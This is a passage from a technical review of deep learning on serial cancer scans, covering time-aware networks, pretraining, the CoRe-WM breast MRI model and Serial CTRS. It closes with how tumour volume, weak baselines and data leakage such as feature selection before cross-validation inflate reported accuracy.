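Other networks add the time to each scan's vector without changing the attention formula. Tito Cruz and colleagues' breast MRI model converts the days since the pre-treatment scan into a short list of numbers. The list includes a logarithm, which makes the difference between days 10 and 20 larger than the difference between days 160 and 170. If a patient misses a visit, a mask sets that visit's attention weight to zero.

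### Five designs on the same brain scans

Studies rarely compare these designs on the same patients. *STRIDE* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does so for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer in which pseudoprogression is common after radiation. The networks used two MRI scans taken after treatment to classify the patient as having stable disease, pseudoprogression or true progression. The dataset had 98 patients and 181 pairs of scans. The AUCs are averages over the three classes and ten rounds of cross-validation.

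| Design | AUC |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.66 |
| Joining the two scans' features directly | 0.68 |
| Siamese comparison | 0.74 |
| Transformer | 0.77 |
| STRIDE | 0.82 |

STRIDE uses the interval to scale the change it expects between the two scans. If z₁ is the vector for the earlier scan, its estimate for the later one is:

ẑ₂ = z₁ + ln(1 + Δt/52) × (g ⊙ Δz)

Here Δt is the interval in weeks, Δz is a change that the network calculates from both scans, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 for each entry. The logarithm is 0.21 for 12 weeks and 0.41 for 26 weeks, so the same Δz produces about twice as much change over the longer interval. The network then classifies the patient from both the real and estimated vectors.

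The order of the designs is plausible, but the comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage because it had only two scans to read each time. Pretraining may also have affected the ranking. Guo and colleagues first trained STRIDE on 499 pairs of scans from another glioblastoma dataset, labelled with experts' response ratings, but they do not list pretraining among the settings shared by all five designs. Without it, STRIDE's AUC was 0.63, lower than that of any other design.

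Adding the time between scans seems to have helped STRIDE little, raising the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.70 when the team built it up in stages. The team also gave every pair of scans the patient's overall label, even if the decisive change came at a later visit, so the scores do not measure how accurate a diagnosis would be on a given day.

### Why small cohorts lead to pretraining

A network can easily memorise its training patients when the cohort is small, and strict entry criteria shrink cohorts further. *A self-supervised multimodal deep learning approach to differentiate post-radiotherapy progression from pseudoprogression* used the same public collection of 180 glioblastoma patients as STRIDE, but only 59 had the required scans and a diagnosis of either progression or pseudoprogression. Hospitals have far more scans than labelled outcomes, so the researchers first trained their network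 on 2,317 brain tumour cases without using their outcomes.

In self-supervised pretraining, the training targets come from the scans themselves. One common form hides part of a scan and trains the network to fill it in. Another, contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of a scan and trains the network to give them similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different scans apart. Developers then fine-tune or freeze the network, as they do with one pretrained on photographs.

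A foundation model is a network pretrained on a large, varied dataset and then reused for many tasks. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a family of them trained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes, compared with 148,000 or 155,000 scans for the models in the previous section. Cancer-specific datasets are smaller. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) lists one model trained on about 11,500 tumours from 2,300 patients.

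Training on larger collections of scans has not yet solved outcome prediction. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) introduced VoxelFM, trained on more than 137,000 CT studies, and compared it with four earlier CT foundation models. Only VoxelFM predicted survival better than chance, although the other four had learned features that were useful for other tasks.

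Radiotherapy departments are an unusually good source of serial scans because they often take a quick cone-beam CT to position the patient before a treatment session. *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026) used such scans for pretraining and found that fully fine-tuned networks consistently beat networks without pretraining. On one task, recognising whether the patient had a feeding tube, the fine-tuned networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.97. The tube is visible on the image, so this task is much easier than predicting how a tumour will behave.

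Foundation models do not always remove the manual work either. *Empirical investigation of 3D CT Foundation Models and Unsupervised Adaptation* (2026) tested four of them on predicting the recurrence of head and neck cancer, and still needed an expert's outline of the tumour to crop each scan. Most of these models also learn from one scan at a time. Their vectors describe what a single scan looks like, so a separate network must learn what a change between two vectors means, again from a small group of patients.

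### Learning the order of scans

Agrawal, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Time Irreversibility with Order-Contrastive Pre-training*, pretrained a model on pairs of segments from patients' histories. They swapped the segments in half of the pairs and trained the model to recognise which pairs were in the right order. To do this, the model must find features that change in one direction, such as signs of a worsening chronic disease. These features are often useful for predicting outcomes too. The method outperformed ordinary training and other kinds of pretraining when labelled data were scarce.

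*Longitudinal Risk Prediction for Pediatric Glioma with Temporal Deep Learning*, a 2025 preprint by Tak, Garomsa and colleagues, applied the idea to childhood glioma, a brain tumour that can return years after surgery. The study used 3,994 MRI scans from 715 patients. The team built 3,531 series of up to 12 scans from 278 children in Boston, leaving some in the right order and shuffling others. The network learned to tell them apart with 72% accuracy. The team then fine-tuned it to predict whether, within a year of the latest scan, the tumour would return or progress, or the child would die or need a change of care. The table gives the AUCs.

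| Test group | Patients | One scan | Series, no pretraining | Series, order pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, low-grade | 67 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Children's Brain Tumor Network, low-grade | 61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| RadART, low-grade | 35 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Boston, high-grade | 34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Order pretraining helped in every group, and most in the Children's Brain Tumor Network, where a network trained from scratch on the series did little better than guessing. For that group, the team fine-tuned the Boston network on 240 other patients from the same source. The team tested the finished Boston model on the RadART and high-grade groups, but these were so small that the AUC for RadART could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.95.

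The network may have learned some of this from cues other than the tumour. Children's brains grow and hospitals replace their scanners, and either could reveal the order of two scans. Tak and colleagues argue that most of the change between scans occurs around the remaining tumour and the surgical cavity, and their maps of the network's focus highlight those areas in sample patients. Tak and colleagues also padded each series to 12 scans with blank images. The number of blanks shows roughly how far a child is into follow-up, which may itself predict recurrence. The single-scan network did not have this information.

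Performance improved with more scans up to a point. It peaked at three to ten scans in the preprint, depending on the group, and plateaued at three to six in the published paper.

### CoRe-WM: predicting the next scan

To put scans in order, a network only has to answer yes or no for each series. Predicting the next scan is harder because the network has to learn how a tumour usually changes between visits. In *CoRe-WM*, published in October 2026, Zhao, Chen and colleagues took this approach with breast MRI. They call the system a world model, meaning a network that predicts the next state of something from its current state and the action taken. Here the state is the tumour and the action is the drug treatment.

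The CoRe-WM study used data from I-SPY2, a trial of drugs given before breast cancer surgery. Tito Cruz and colleagues also drew their patients from this trial. Patients had scans before treatment, early in treatment, between drug regimens and just before surgery. Of the 808 patients in the CoRe-WM study, 275 had a pCR. Each patient has one outcome but up to three steps from one scan to the next, and the network predicts 192 numbers for each step.

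Training works as follows.

1. A convolutional network, the encoder, converts each MRI visit into a vector of 192 numbers. The system adds information from nine measurements of the tumour's size, shape and position.
2. A transformer takes the vectors up to the current visit, along with the patient's profile and drugs, and predicts the vector of the next visit. The profile consists of age, hormone receptor status, HER2 status and MammaPrint, a gene test of the tumour.
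3. A second copy of the encoder converts the real next scan into a vector. The loss is the squared difference between this vector and the prediction.
4. A smaller pathway uses the nine measurements to predict how the tumour's volume, shape and brightness will change. It produces a "response state" of 64 numbers.
5. The developers freeze all the weights and fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts pCR from the response states. This is the first time they use the outcomes.

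The system predicts a vector instead of an image, so it does not have to reproduce details such as noise. But an encoder could make the next scan's vector perfectly predictable by giving every scan the same vector. To discourage this, the second encoder is not trained directly. After each step, its weights become 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the first encoder's, so the prediction target changes slowly. A penalty also keeps the vectors of different scans spread out.

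Zhao and colleagues tested the system by five-fold cross-validation in I-SPY2. They then applied it to 156 patients from the earlier I-SPY1 trial, 41 of whom had a pCR. The sensitivities are for a cut-off chosen in I-SPY2.

| Scans used | AUC, I-SPY2 | AUC, I-SPY1 | Sensitivity, I-SPY1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.73 | 0.74 | 76% |
| Plus early treatment | 0.75 | 0.73 | 56% |
| Plus between regimens | 0.76 | 0.71 | 37% |

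In I-SPY2, two more scans raised the AUC by 0.03, less than the typical variation between the five test folds. In I-SPY1, they lowered it by 0.03. That fall could easily be chance, since there were only 41 pCRs and the interval around the final AUC runs from 0.61 to 0.80. Still, I-SPY1 did not reproduce the benefit of extra scans, although the overall AUC held up. Sensitivity also dropped, and at the I-SPY2 cut-off the three-scan model missed nearly two-thirds of the patients with a pCR.

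The researchers also ran a test called an ablation, building the system up one part at a time, using the first two scans, to see where its accuracy came from.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.58 |
| Plus patient profile | 0.71 |
| Plus drugs given | 0.71 |
| Plus tumour measurements | 0.74 |
| Plus response state | 0.75 |
| Plus training on measured changes | 0.75 |

By far the largest gain came from the patient profile, which doctors know before the first scan. Of patients with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer, 18% had a pCR, compared with 47% of those with HER2-positive cancer and 43% of those with triple-negative cancer, which lacks all three receptors. Ranking the 808 patients by these three rates alone gives an AUC of 0.65, which is higher than that of the images-only version.

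CoRe-WM scored 0.76 and a GRU trained on the same three scans scored 0.58, but the GRU had no patient profile. In the ablation, CoRe-WM without the profile also scored 0.58, though with two scans. Predicting the next scan therefore gave no clear advantage when both networks had only images. A fairer comparison is with an earlier two-stage network that also used clinical data. It scored 0.70 with two scans in I-SPY2, below CoRe-WM's 0.75, but 0.76 in I-SPY1, slightly above CoRe-WM's 0.73.

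None of the models in the comparison used the profile without images. Tito Cruz and colleagues tested a model without images on I-SPY2 patients. Their logistic regression used only clinical data and drugs, and had an AUC of 0.69. Their test set and clinical variables were different, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much the scans added to CoRe-WM.

Results within each cancer subtype are more encouraging, because receptor status cannot explain them. With three scans, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 in all three subtypes. In triple-negative cancer, it rose from 0.64 with the first scan to 0.71 with three. This is the clearest sign that later scans helped, although the researchers call the finding exploratory.

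Shuffling the patient profiles, but not the scans, among people on similar drugs cut the three-scan AUC from 0.76 to 0.65. Shuffling the drugs among patients with the same receptor status cut it from 0.76 to 0.73. The system uses the treatment information, but receptor status largely determined which drugs a patient could receive in I-SPY2. The researchers warn that the results do not show what would have happened on a different drug.

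CoRe-WM's response state is closely tied to tumour size, as expected, because tumour volume was both an input and a training target. A simple model used the change in response state to estimate tumour shrinkage, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with measured shrinkage. Much of what CoRe-WM tracks over time is therefore tumour size, which software could measure directly.

Pretraining on scan order did worse in the same tests. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt BSTNet, a breast MRI network that learns the order of scans, and gave it a new final layer. It scored 0.66 in I-SPY2 but only 0.44 in I-SPY1, which is no better than guessing. Their version may not perform as well as the original, but the result shows that the gains in childhood glioma do not automatically extend to other cancers.

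| Design | Scans needed | Handling of irregular visits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired (Siamese) network | Two | Ignores the interval unless developers add it | Poor alignment can look like change, and other scans go unused |
| Time-aware attention | Any number, but at least two to capture change | Uses the actual dates and can skip missed visits | Little evidence that the time term itself improves predictions |
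| Temporal-order pretraining | At least two per patient, preferably more | Uses the order but not the intervals | Can learn from brain growth or a new scanner instead of the tumour |
| Next-scan prediction (CoRe-WM) | At least two for pretraining, one or more for prediction | Uses the planned visit number, not the date | Images alone predicted poorly, and later scans did not help in a second trial |

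## What serial deep learning adds to tumour size and clinical data

A deep learning model can have high accuracy yet add little to tumour size and clinical data. The lung cancer network of Xu and colleagues predicted pathological response no better than the change in tumour volume did, and most of CoRe-WM's accuracy came from information doctors had before the first scan. A high AUC does not reveal this problem, and a model can even pass external validation with it, as one of the best-known radiomics signatures did.

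### A signature that followed tumour volume

In 2014, Aerts and colleagues reduced 440 radiomic features to four and used Cox regression to fit them to the survival of 422 people with lung cancer. One feature described brightness, one shape and two texture. The four-feature signature had a C-index of 0.65 to 0.69 in three groups of patients from other hospitals, one with lung cancer and two with head and neck cancer. Later studies confirmed it in three more groups.

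Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019) then tested whether the signature's performance depended on texture. They kept each tumour's outline but randomly shuffled the brightness values of its voxels, which destroys all texture. In a group with head and neck cancer, the signature's C-index was 0.64 on both the real and the shuffled scans. Tumour volume alone predicted survival just as well (p = 0.90 for the difference).

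Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, explain how this happened. Three of the four features were strongly correlated with tumour volume, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.99. The brightness feature, called energy, is the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour. A tumour of 1,000 voxels, each with a brightness of 50, has an energy of 2.5 million. One twice as wide and equally bright has 8,000 voxels and an energy of 20 million. When Welch and colleagues corrected the features for volume, much of this correlation disappeared and predictive power fell. Only the shape feature added information of its own.

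Aerts and colleagues' feature selection probably favoured volume. They kept features that predicted survival and changed little between repeat scans and between different outlines of the same tumour, and volume does both well. Because volume predicts survival at almost any hospital, six successful external tests could not reveal the problem.

Putz and Fietkau think the signature had some value. Aerts and colleagues had found that adding it to tumour volume raised the C-index in all three of their external groups, from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68. Welch and colleagues also used different software to calculate the features. But the signature added only 0.01 to 0.03 to the C-index, which is a much weaker result than a C-index of 0.69 suggests.

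Other researchers have since tried to remove the influence of size. *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes* describes a kidney cancer study that excluded 473 of 1,160 features for this reason, and a breast MRI study in which some features still varied with volume after correction. In *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, a version of a radiomics signature that did not depend on tumour size or slice thickness still separated kidney cancer patients into groups with different survival.

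Delta-radiomics, which uses the change in each feature between two scans, has the same problem. If a feature is proportional to volume, its percentage change equals the percentage change in volume. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* cites a systematic review of 13 delta-radiomics studies that found low quality overall and no prospective validation. The same paper describes a single-scan study of 88 people with melanoma in the brain, in which the leading MRI feature was no longer significantly associated with survival once the researchers adjusted for other variables.

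### How to measure what a network adds

To show that a network adds information, developers need to test two models on the same patients. The baseline model uses tumour volume before treatment, its change by the landmark time, and the clinical data that doctors already have. The second model adds the network's score. For immunotherapy, *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* lists information that a new score must improve on, including the tumour's level of PD-L1 (a protein that helps doctors choose checkpoint inhibitors), the extent of disease, general fitness, blood tests and the doctor's assessment.

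The baseline should use the actual change in size, not the RECIST category. A 29% fall and a 19% rise in the summed diameters both count as stable disease, so a model given only the category cannot distinguish them. SWOG's *Tumor Size Change Correlates Linearly with OS* (2023) describes an analysis of a checkpoint inhibitor trial in which survival varied steadily with the change in the summed diameters and did not jump at the RECIST thresholds.

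A well-chosen size measurement can be hard for deep learning to improve on. *Clinical Validation of Mathematically Derived Early Tumor Dynamics for Solid Tumors* tested a growth rate calculated at the first CT scan after patients started the checkpoint inhibitor durvalumab, about six weeks into treatment. Models that combined this growth rate with other variables predicted survival with a C-index of 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the cancer. The growth rate also improved models that already contained RECIST and tumour DNA levels in the blood.

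The most direct measure of the gain is the difference between the two models' AUCs, with a confidence interval. Both models score the same patients, so their errors tend to be correlated, and comparing two separate intervals ignores this. Suppose that in 200 patients, half of whom die within a year, the AUC is 0.75 for the baseline and 0.79 with the network's score. If we treat these as results from different patients, the interval for the difference is about −0.05 to 0.13. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, accounting for it narrows the interval to about 0 to 0.08.

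Developers usually find this interval with a paired bootstrap. The computer draws 200 patients at random from the 200, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs on that draw and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

A likelihood ratio test is more sensitive. For survival, the developers fit two Cox models to the test patients, one with only the baseline variables and one that adds the network's score. The test statistic is twice the fall in the Cox loss. If the loss falls from 412.0 to 408.5, the statistic is 7.0. For one added variable, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 7.0 gives p = 0.008. The network must not have been trained on these patients.

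A low p-value shows that the score probably adds something, but the amount may be tiny. Suppose the baseline has an AUC of 0.75, and a new score, unrelated to the baseline, multiplies the odds of death by 1.5 for each standard deviation. In 600 patients, half of whom die, the p-value for that association would be far below the usual threshold. But if both scores follow bell curves, adding the new one raises the AUC only to 0.77.

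A significant hazard ratio has the same limitation. It also doesn't show, on its own, that a score adds information beyond volume, since a score that only measured volume would have a significant hazard ratio too. The size of the ratio also depends on how developers group patients. For the same score, comparing the top tenth of patients with the bottom tenth gives a larger hazard ratio than comparing the top half with the bottom half.

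### Serial CTRS in lung cancer

*Deep-Learning Serial CT Prediction of Survival* (Sako, Kurland and colleagues, January 2026) is one of the largest tests of deep learning on serial scans. It included 1,830 people with advanced lung cancer who were taking checkpoint inhibitors, alone or with other drugs. The system, called the Serial CT Response Score (Serial CTRS), uses a chest CT from before treatment and another from about 12 weeks into it. A convolutional network extracts features from both scans without anyone having to outline the tumours, and a survival model converts those features into a probability of surviving 12 months.

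The team developed the score on 1,171 patients from routine care, then tested it on 605 others from ten institutions in the United States and Europe and on 54 people in GARNET, an early-phase trial of the checkpoint inhibitor dostarlimab. For each 10-point rise in the predicted probability of survival, the death rate was 26% lower in routine care (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.79) and 55% lower in GARNET (0.45, 0.32 to 0.65). These figures are adjusted for age, sex, PD-L1, tumour type under the microscope and tumour volume.

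In routine care, patients in the low-survival group died at 6.19 times the rate of those in the high-survival group (interval 4.12 to 9.28). In GARNET the hazard ratio was 18.00, but the interval (5.40 to 59.97) was wide enough to imply that at least one group had about five deaths or fewer. The GARNET result therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

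The table compares the score with RECIST and the change in tumour volume, measured on the same scans. The routine-care figures for these two measures come from Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Serial imaging-based deep learning effectively predicts survival in immunotherapy-treated NSCLC*, and the GARNET row comes from a press release by the score's developer, *Onc.AI Announces Presentation of Breakthrough-Designated AI Model Evaluated in Clinical Trial Data* (2025). The last two rows come from an earlier analysis with 485 test patients, Sako, Schmidt and colleagues' *Deep Learning Serial CT Response Score Predicts Overall Survival in Advanced NSCLC*. That analysis used groups of the same size for all three measures, so differences in group size cannot explain the results.

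| Hazard ratio for death | Serial CTRS | RECIST | Volume change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low v high survival, routine care | 6.19 (4.12–9.28) | 3.79 | 4.55 |
| Intermediate v high survival, GARNET | 2.91 (1.16–7.31) | 1.34 (0.57–3.13) | 1.00 (0.43–2.34) |
| Poor v middle response, earlier analysis | 4.01 (2.97–5.41) | 2.32 (1.71–3.15) | 2.86 (2.12–3.87) |
| Good v middle response, earlier analysis | 0.33 (0.22–0.48) | 0.41 (0.28–0.59) | 0.31 (0.21–0.47) |

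Serial CTRS did better than RECIST in every row. Its advantage over volume change is less certain. In routine care, the hazard ratio for volume change (4.55) falls inside the interval for Serial CTRS. In the earlier analysis, the score was better at identifying patients who would do badly, but volume change was just as good at identifying those who would do well. In GARNET, however, the score separated the intermediate group from the high-survival group and volume change did not. GARNET had so few patients that chance could explain the disagreement.

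The adjusted hazard ratios are also inconclusive. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, the 2026 analysis adjusted for tumour volume before treatment, so a network that had learned to measure shrinkage would still look like an independent predictor. The earlier analysis is more informative because it adjusted for volume change, along with PD-L1, age, sex and the number of previous treatments, and the score remained significant. Neither list of adjustments includes general fitness or blood tests. A chest CT also shows muscle, emphysema and fluid around the lungs, so the score may partly reflect how frail a patient is. That could still be useful, but a doctor may already know it.

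### Patients with stable disease

A better score would be most useful for patients with stable disease, because RECIST gives their doctors little guidance. In the earlier analysis, the AUC for 12-month survival in this group was 0.74 (0.65 to 0.82) for Serial CTRS and 0.62 (0.52 to 0.72) for volume change. In the 2026 study, the score also predicted survival in these patients.

The result in patients with stable disease is the best evidence that the network detects something other than size. But volume change is bound to predict less well in this group, because stable disease by definition excludes the tumours that shrank or grew the most. A baseline that combined volume change with original tumour volume and clinical data might have narrowed the gap with the network.

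A second company has reported a similar advantage over a continuous measure of size. Altis Labs (2025) applied its serial network, IPRO-Δ, to scans taken before treatment and at week 13 from 165 people in a lung cancer trial. The hazard ratio for death was 1.72 (1.38 to 2.15) for the network's score and 1.14 (0.94 to 1.38) for the percentage change in summed diameters. The network was again compared only with change in size, not with a full baseline model.

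### Company involvement and retrospective data

Sako works for Onc.AI and has stock options in the company, according to The ASCO Post's *Deep-Learning CT Biomarker Predicts Survival Better Than Traditional Measures*. GSK, which makes dostarlimab, funded GARNET, and the US National Institutes of Health paid for part of the project. Onc.AI says GSK carried out the GARNET analysis independently and blinded, which should have left less room to adjust the method to the results. The US Food and Drug Administration has also granted Onc.AI a breakthrough designation for the score.

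All the data were retrospective. Patients needed a follow-up scan to receive a score, so the results leave out people who died or became too ill for CT before about 12 weeks. Doctors had already seen the same scans and could change treatment in response, which affected how long patients lived. No doctor used the score, so nobody knows whether it would have led to better decisions. Hospital Healthcare Europe adds that many patients in the development data were censored and that the network saw only the chest, although lung cancer often spreads to the brain, liver and bones. It is also hard to tell which image features drive the score, though AJMC's *Serial CT Response Score Predicts OS in Patients With Advanced NSCLC* (2026) says the team is working on this.

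The team has also tested whether the score could help detect a drug's effect earlier in a trial. *Deep-learning CT biomarker improves early efficacy detection* (Sako, Kurland and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of 50-patient groups drawn at random from a completed lung cancer trial. At 24 weeks, differences in the score between the two groups explained 35% of the variation in their survival hazard ratios, compared with 28% for progression-free survival. At 8 weeks the figures were 10% and 9%. This is not the trial-level evidence that a surrogate endpoint needs, because the groups differed by chance in their patients rather than in the drug they received. Nine of the abstract's ten authors list ties to Onc.AI.

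### Gradient boosting on brain metastases

Simpler models can also score highly on serial scans. In *AI-based response assessment and prediction in longitudinal imaging for brain metastases*, Kuhn, Abler and colleagues (2025) followed 896 tumours in 177 patients after radiosurgery in Lausanne. They used clinical data and 107 radiomic features, including volume, to predict whether each tumour would be gone after a year. Their main method was gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

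The AUC was 0.77 with only the scan from the time of treatment. Adding the first follow-up scan, about 60 days later, raised it to 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92). A graph attention network, which treats the scans as linked points in time and learns how much weight to give each, reached 0.88 with the same two scans. On a second task, separating tumours that had responded from those that had not, gradient boosting did significantly better than the graph network whenever the models had follow-up scans. The graph network's one practical advantage was that a single model could handle any number of scans, while gradient boosting needed a separate model for each combination.

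An AUC of 0.90 is much higher than the results for lung cancer, but the task was easier than predicting survival, which depends on far more than whether one small tumour disappears. Software outlined the tumours and used their volumes to assign the final response, and the same volumes were among the model's inputs. More than half of the tumours that were gone at one year had already vanished by the first follow-up, so for those the model only had to predict that they would not return.

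The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 896 tumours as independent, although patients had about five each on average. The team tested the models only by cross-validation at one hospital. Both methods received the same radiomic features, so the study compares ways of combining scans and does not show what a deep network might find in the images. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of 129 patients that did examine this, in which adding deep features to clinical data and radiomics did not significantly improve predictions of whether radiosurgery would control brain metastases.

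### Radiomics against deep features in breast MRI

In July 2026, Panaite, Buzea and colleagues made that comparison directly in *Longitudinal Breast MRI for Early Treatment-Response Modeling*. They used public MRI scans of 183 people with breast cancer, taken before and early in drug treatment, to predict pCR. They trained on 113 patients and tested on 70, of whom 20 had a pCR.

The researchers first trained two kinds of paired network directly on the images, a small one from scratch and a ResNet pretrained on photographs, with only its later layers adjusted. Both failed. The small network had a test AUC of 0.43 and predicted pCR for every patient, while the ResNet scored 0.50 and predicted it for none. The ResNet had clearly memorised its training patients, as its AUC on them reached 0.998 while its AUC on the validation patients fell to 0.34.

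They then froze the ResNet and used it only to turn each scan into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, made the final prediction from 30 of the numbers that described the change between scans. Another random forest used ten radiomic features from the second scan.

| Inputs | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Age and longest tumour diameter | 0.63 |
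| Radiomic features from the second scan | 0.670 (0.51–0.81) |
| Change in frozen deep embeddings | 0.672 (0.53–0.81) |

The difference between the last two was 0.002, with a paired interval from −0.179 to 0.184. With 70 test patients, either method could be better by a wide margin without the study detecting it, so this result does not show that they are equally good. Panaite and colleagues also tried many versions of each model on the same test patients and reported the best, so the figures for both methods are somewhat optimistic.

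The baseline of age and diameter was weak because it left out hormone receptor and HER2 status. In the CoRe-WM data, receptor subtype alone gave an AUC of 0.65. The ten radiomic features mainly described tumour size and shape, so much of the 0.67 may again come from size. In an earlier public challenge using the same collection of scans, the three best entries scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Teams could combine other types of MRI with clinical data, and these extra inputs may have mattered more than the choice between radiomics and deep features.

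### When deep features are worth the extra complexity

The amount of data seems to matter a great deal. Serial CTRS was developed on data from 1,171 patients, about ten times as many as the breast networks that failed. With one or two hundred patients, it is sensible to start with a few measurements and a simple model, and a frozen network is safer than one trained end to end. But a large dataset does not guarantee a gain, as the colorectal cancer network of Lu and colleagues had data from 1,028 patients and barely improved on tumour size.

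A weak baseline can also make deep learning look better than it is. EMJ's *Deep Learning Models In NSCLC* reports a study of immunotherapy trials in which a deep network predicted the progression of individual tumours with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.57 for radiomics. An AUC of 0.57 is close to guessing, so a comparison with each tumour's size and early growth would be more convincing.

Test sets need to be large enough to detect a realistic gain. If half of the patients have the outcome and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a study needs roughly 800 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in AUC from 0.75 to 0.78. Few serial imaging studies are that large. Developers can also shuffle the voxels inside each tumour, as Welch and colleagues did. If a network predicts just as well afterwards, it is not using texture.

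A network that performs only as well as tumour volume can still be worthwhile if it saves work. In the earlier Serial CTRS analysis, people outlined the tumours by hand to measure the change in volume, while the network needed only the scans. This advantage shrinks as software gets better at outlining tumours reliably without manual work.

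## Data leakage and misleading image cues

A comparison with tumour size means little if the test was unfair. One cause is data leakage, in which a model or its developers get information they would not have in a fair test or in actual use. A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the study data but is not the disease signal the developers intended. The advantage from leakage disappears when the model is used on new patients, but a shortcut can keep working at the hospital that supplied the data and then fail at another.

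Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had looked for errors in published machine learning research. All 22 had found leakage, and together counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Two radiology reviews on the list found errors in 16 of 62 papers and in 39 of 50. These figures don't give a rate for all of radiology, because the reviews chose different papers and looked for different errors. Most reviews in the original survey checked only the papers' text, not their code, so they probably missed some leaks.

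Leakage can also make a complex model look better than a simple one. Kapoor and Narayanan reran published studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Every study that claimed a large advantage over older statistical models contained leakage, and correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage.

### The same patient in training and testing

Serial studies are especially prone to leakage because each patient contributes several scans, and often several tumours. Suppose 100 patients have five brain tumours each, and the developers put a random 80% of the tumours in the training set. Each tumour in the test set then has a more than 99% chance of coming from a patient who also has a tumour in the training set. The two tumours share a skull, a scanner and a drug, and they often have the same outcome. A network can therefore score well by recognising the patient and repeating the outcome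 it has memorised.

Overlapping series, like those in the pancreatic cancer study by Cheng and colleagues, make this worse because a random split can put the same images in both the training and test sets.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of having the same person's recordings in both the training and test data, using voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease. In a dataset of 195 recordings from 32 people, the AUC was 0.89 when they split the data by recording and 0.78 when they split it by person, although the two tests also differed in a few other settings. In a second dataset, with 5,875 recordings from 42 people, the tests differed only in the split. A model of disease severity seemed to explain about 10% of the variation when the data were split by recording, but on new people it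 did worse than predicting the average severity for everyone.

Data also leaks when developers split CT scans by slice, because neighbouring slices look almost identical. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a study of lung CT scans from 110 patients in which accuracy was 81% to 83% when the data were split by patient and higher when they were split by slice.

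### How random numbers can give an AUC of 0.99

Splitting the data by patient does not prevent leakage if the developers have already used the test patients to choose the model's inputs. Suppose a team has 40 patients, 20 of whom had a pCR, and gives each patient 1,000 random numbers as features. None of these features can predict response, but with so few patients their AUCs vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. About ten features will have an AUC above 0.74 or below 0.26.

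The team keeps those ten, reverses the ones that are negatively correlated with the outcome, and adds them up. Their average AUC is about 0.77, but the sum reaches about 0.99 because all ten are somewhat predictive in these 40 patients and their errors partly cancel out.

The team then runs five-fold cross-validation, training on 32 patients and testing on a different eight in each round. The AUC stays at about 0.99 because the team chose the features using all 40 patients, including those in the test sets. If the team instead chooses ten features in each round using only the 32 training patients, the chance match between those features and the outcome doesn't carry over to the other eight. The AUC then averages 0.5, as it would in new patients.

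*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared the two procedures on ten public radiomics datasets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis did the same with gene activity in blood samples from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The table shows their result and three of Demircioğlu's.

| Data | Patients | Features | AUC, features chosen before the split | AUC, features chosen inside each training fold |
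|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer CT | 183 | 1,004 | 0.770 | 0.621 |
| Prostate cancer MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 1.000 | 0.854 |
| Prostate cancer MRI, second dataset | 260 | 264 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Parkinson's blood samples | 59 | 22,277 | 0.998 | 0.711 |

The error did the least harm in the dataset with about as many patients as features, and Demircioğlu found the same pattern across all ten datasets. Even the correct figures from the radiomics datasets are slightly optimistic, because each comes from the best of many models. *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer* estimates that 10% to 15% of radiomics studies that rely only on cross-validation contain this error.

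The remedy is nested cross-validation, which chooses the features and the model in an inner round of testing that uses only the training patients. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, tried it on 60 people with glioblastoma, using 1,284 MRI features. Choosing features on all 60 patients first overstated the AUC by 8% to 9% for death within six months and by 14% to 27% for death within a year. With nested cross-validation, the radiomics model had an AUC of 0.59 for one-year death, not much better than guessing. Its AUC for six-month death was higher, at 0.82, but only 16 patients had died by then. Tumour surface area was the only feature that the procedure chose in nearly every round.

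### Scaling and harmonising on the whole dataset

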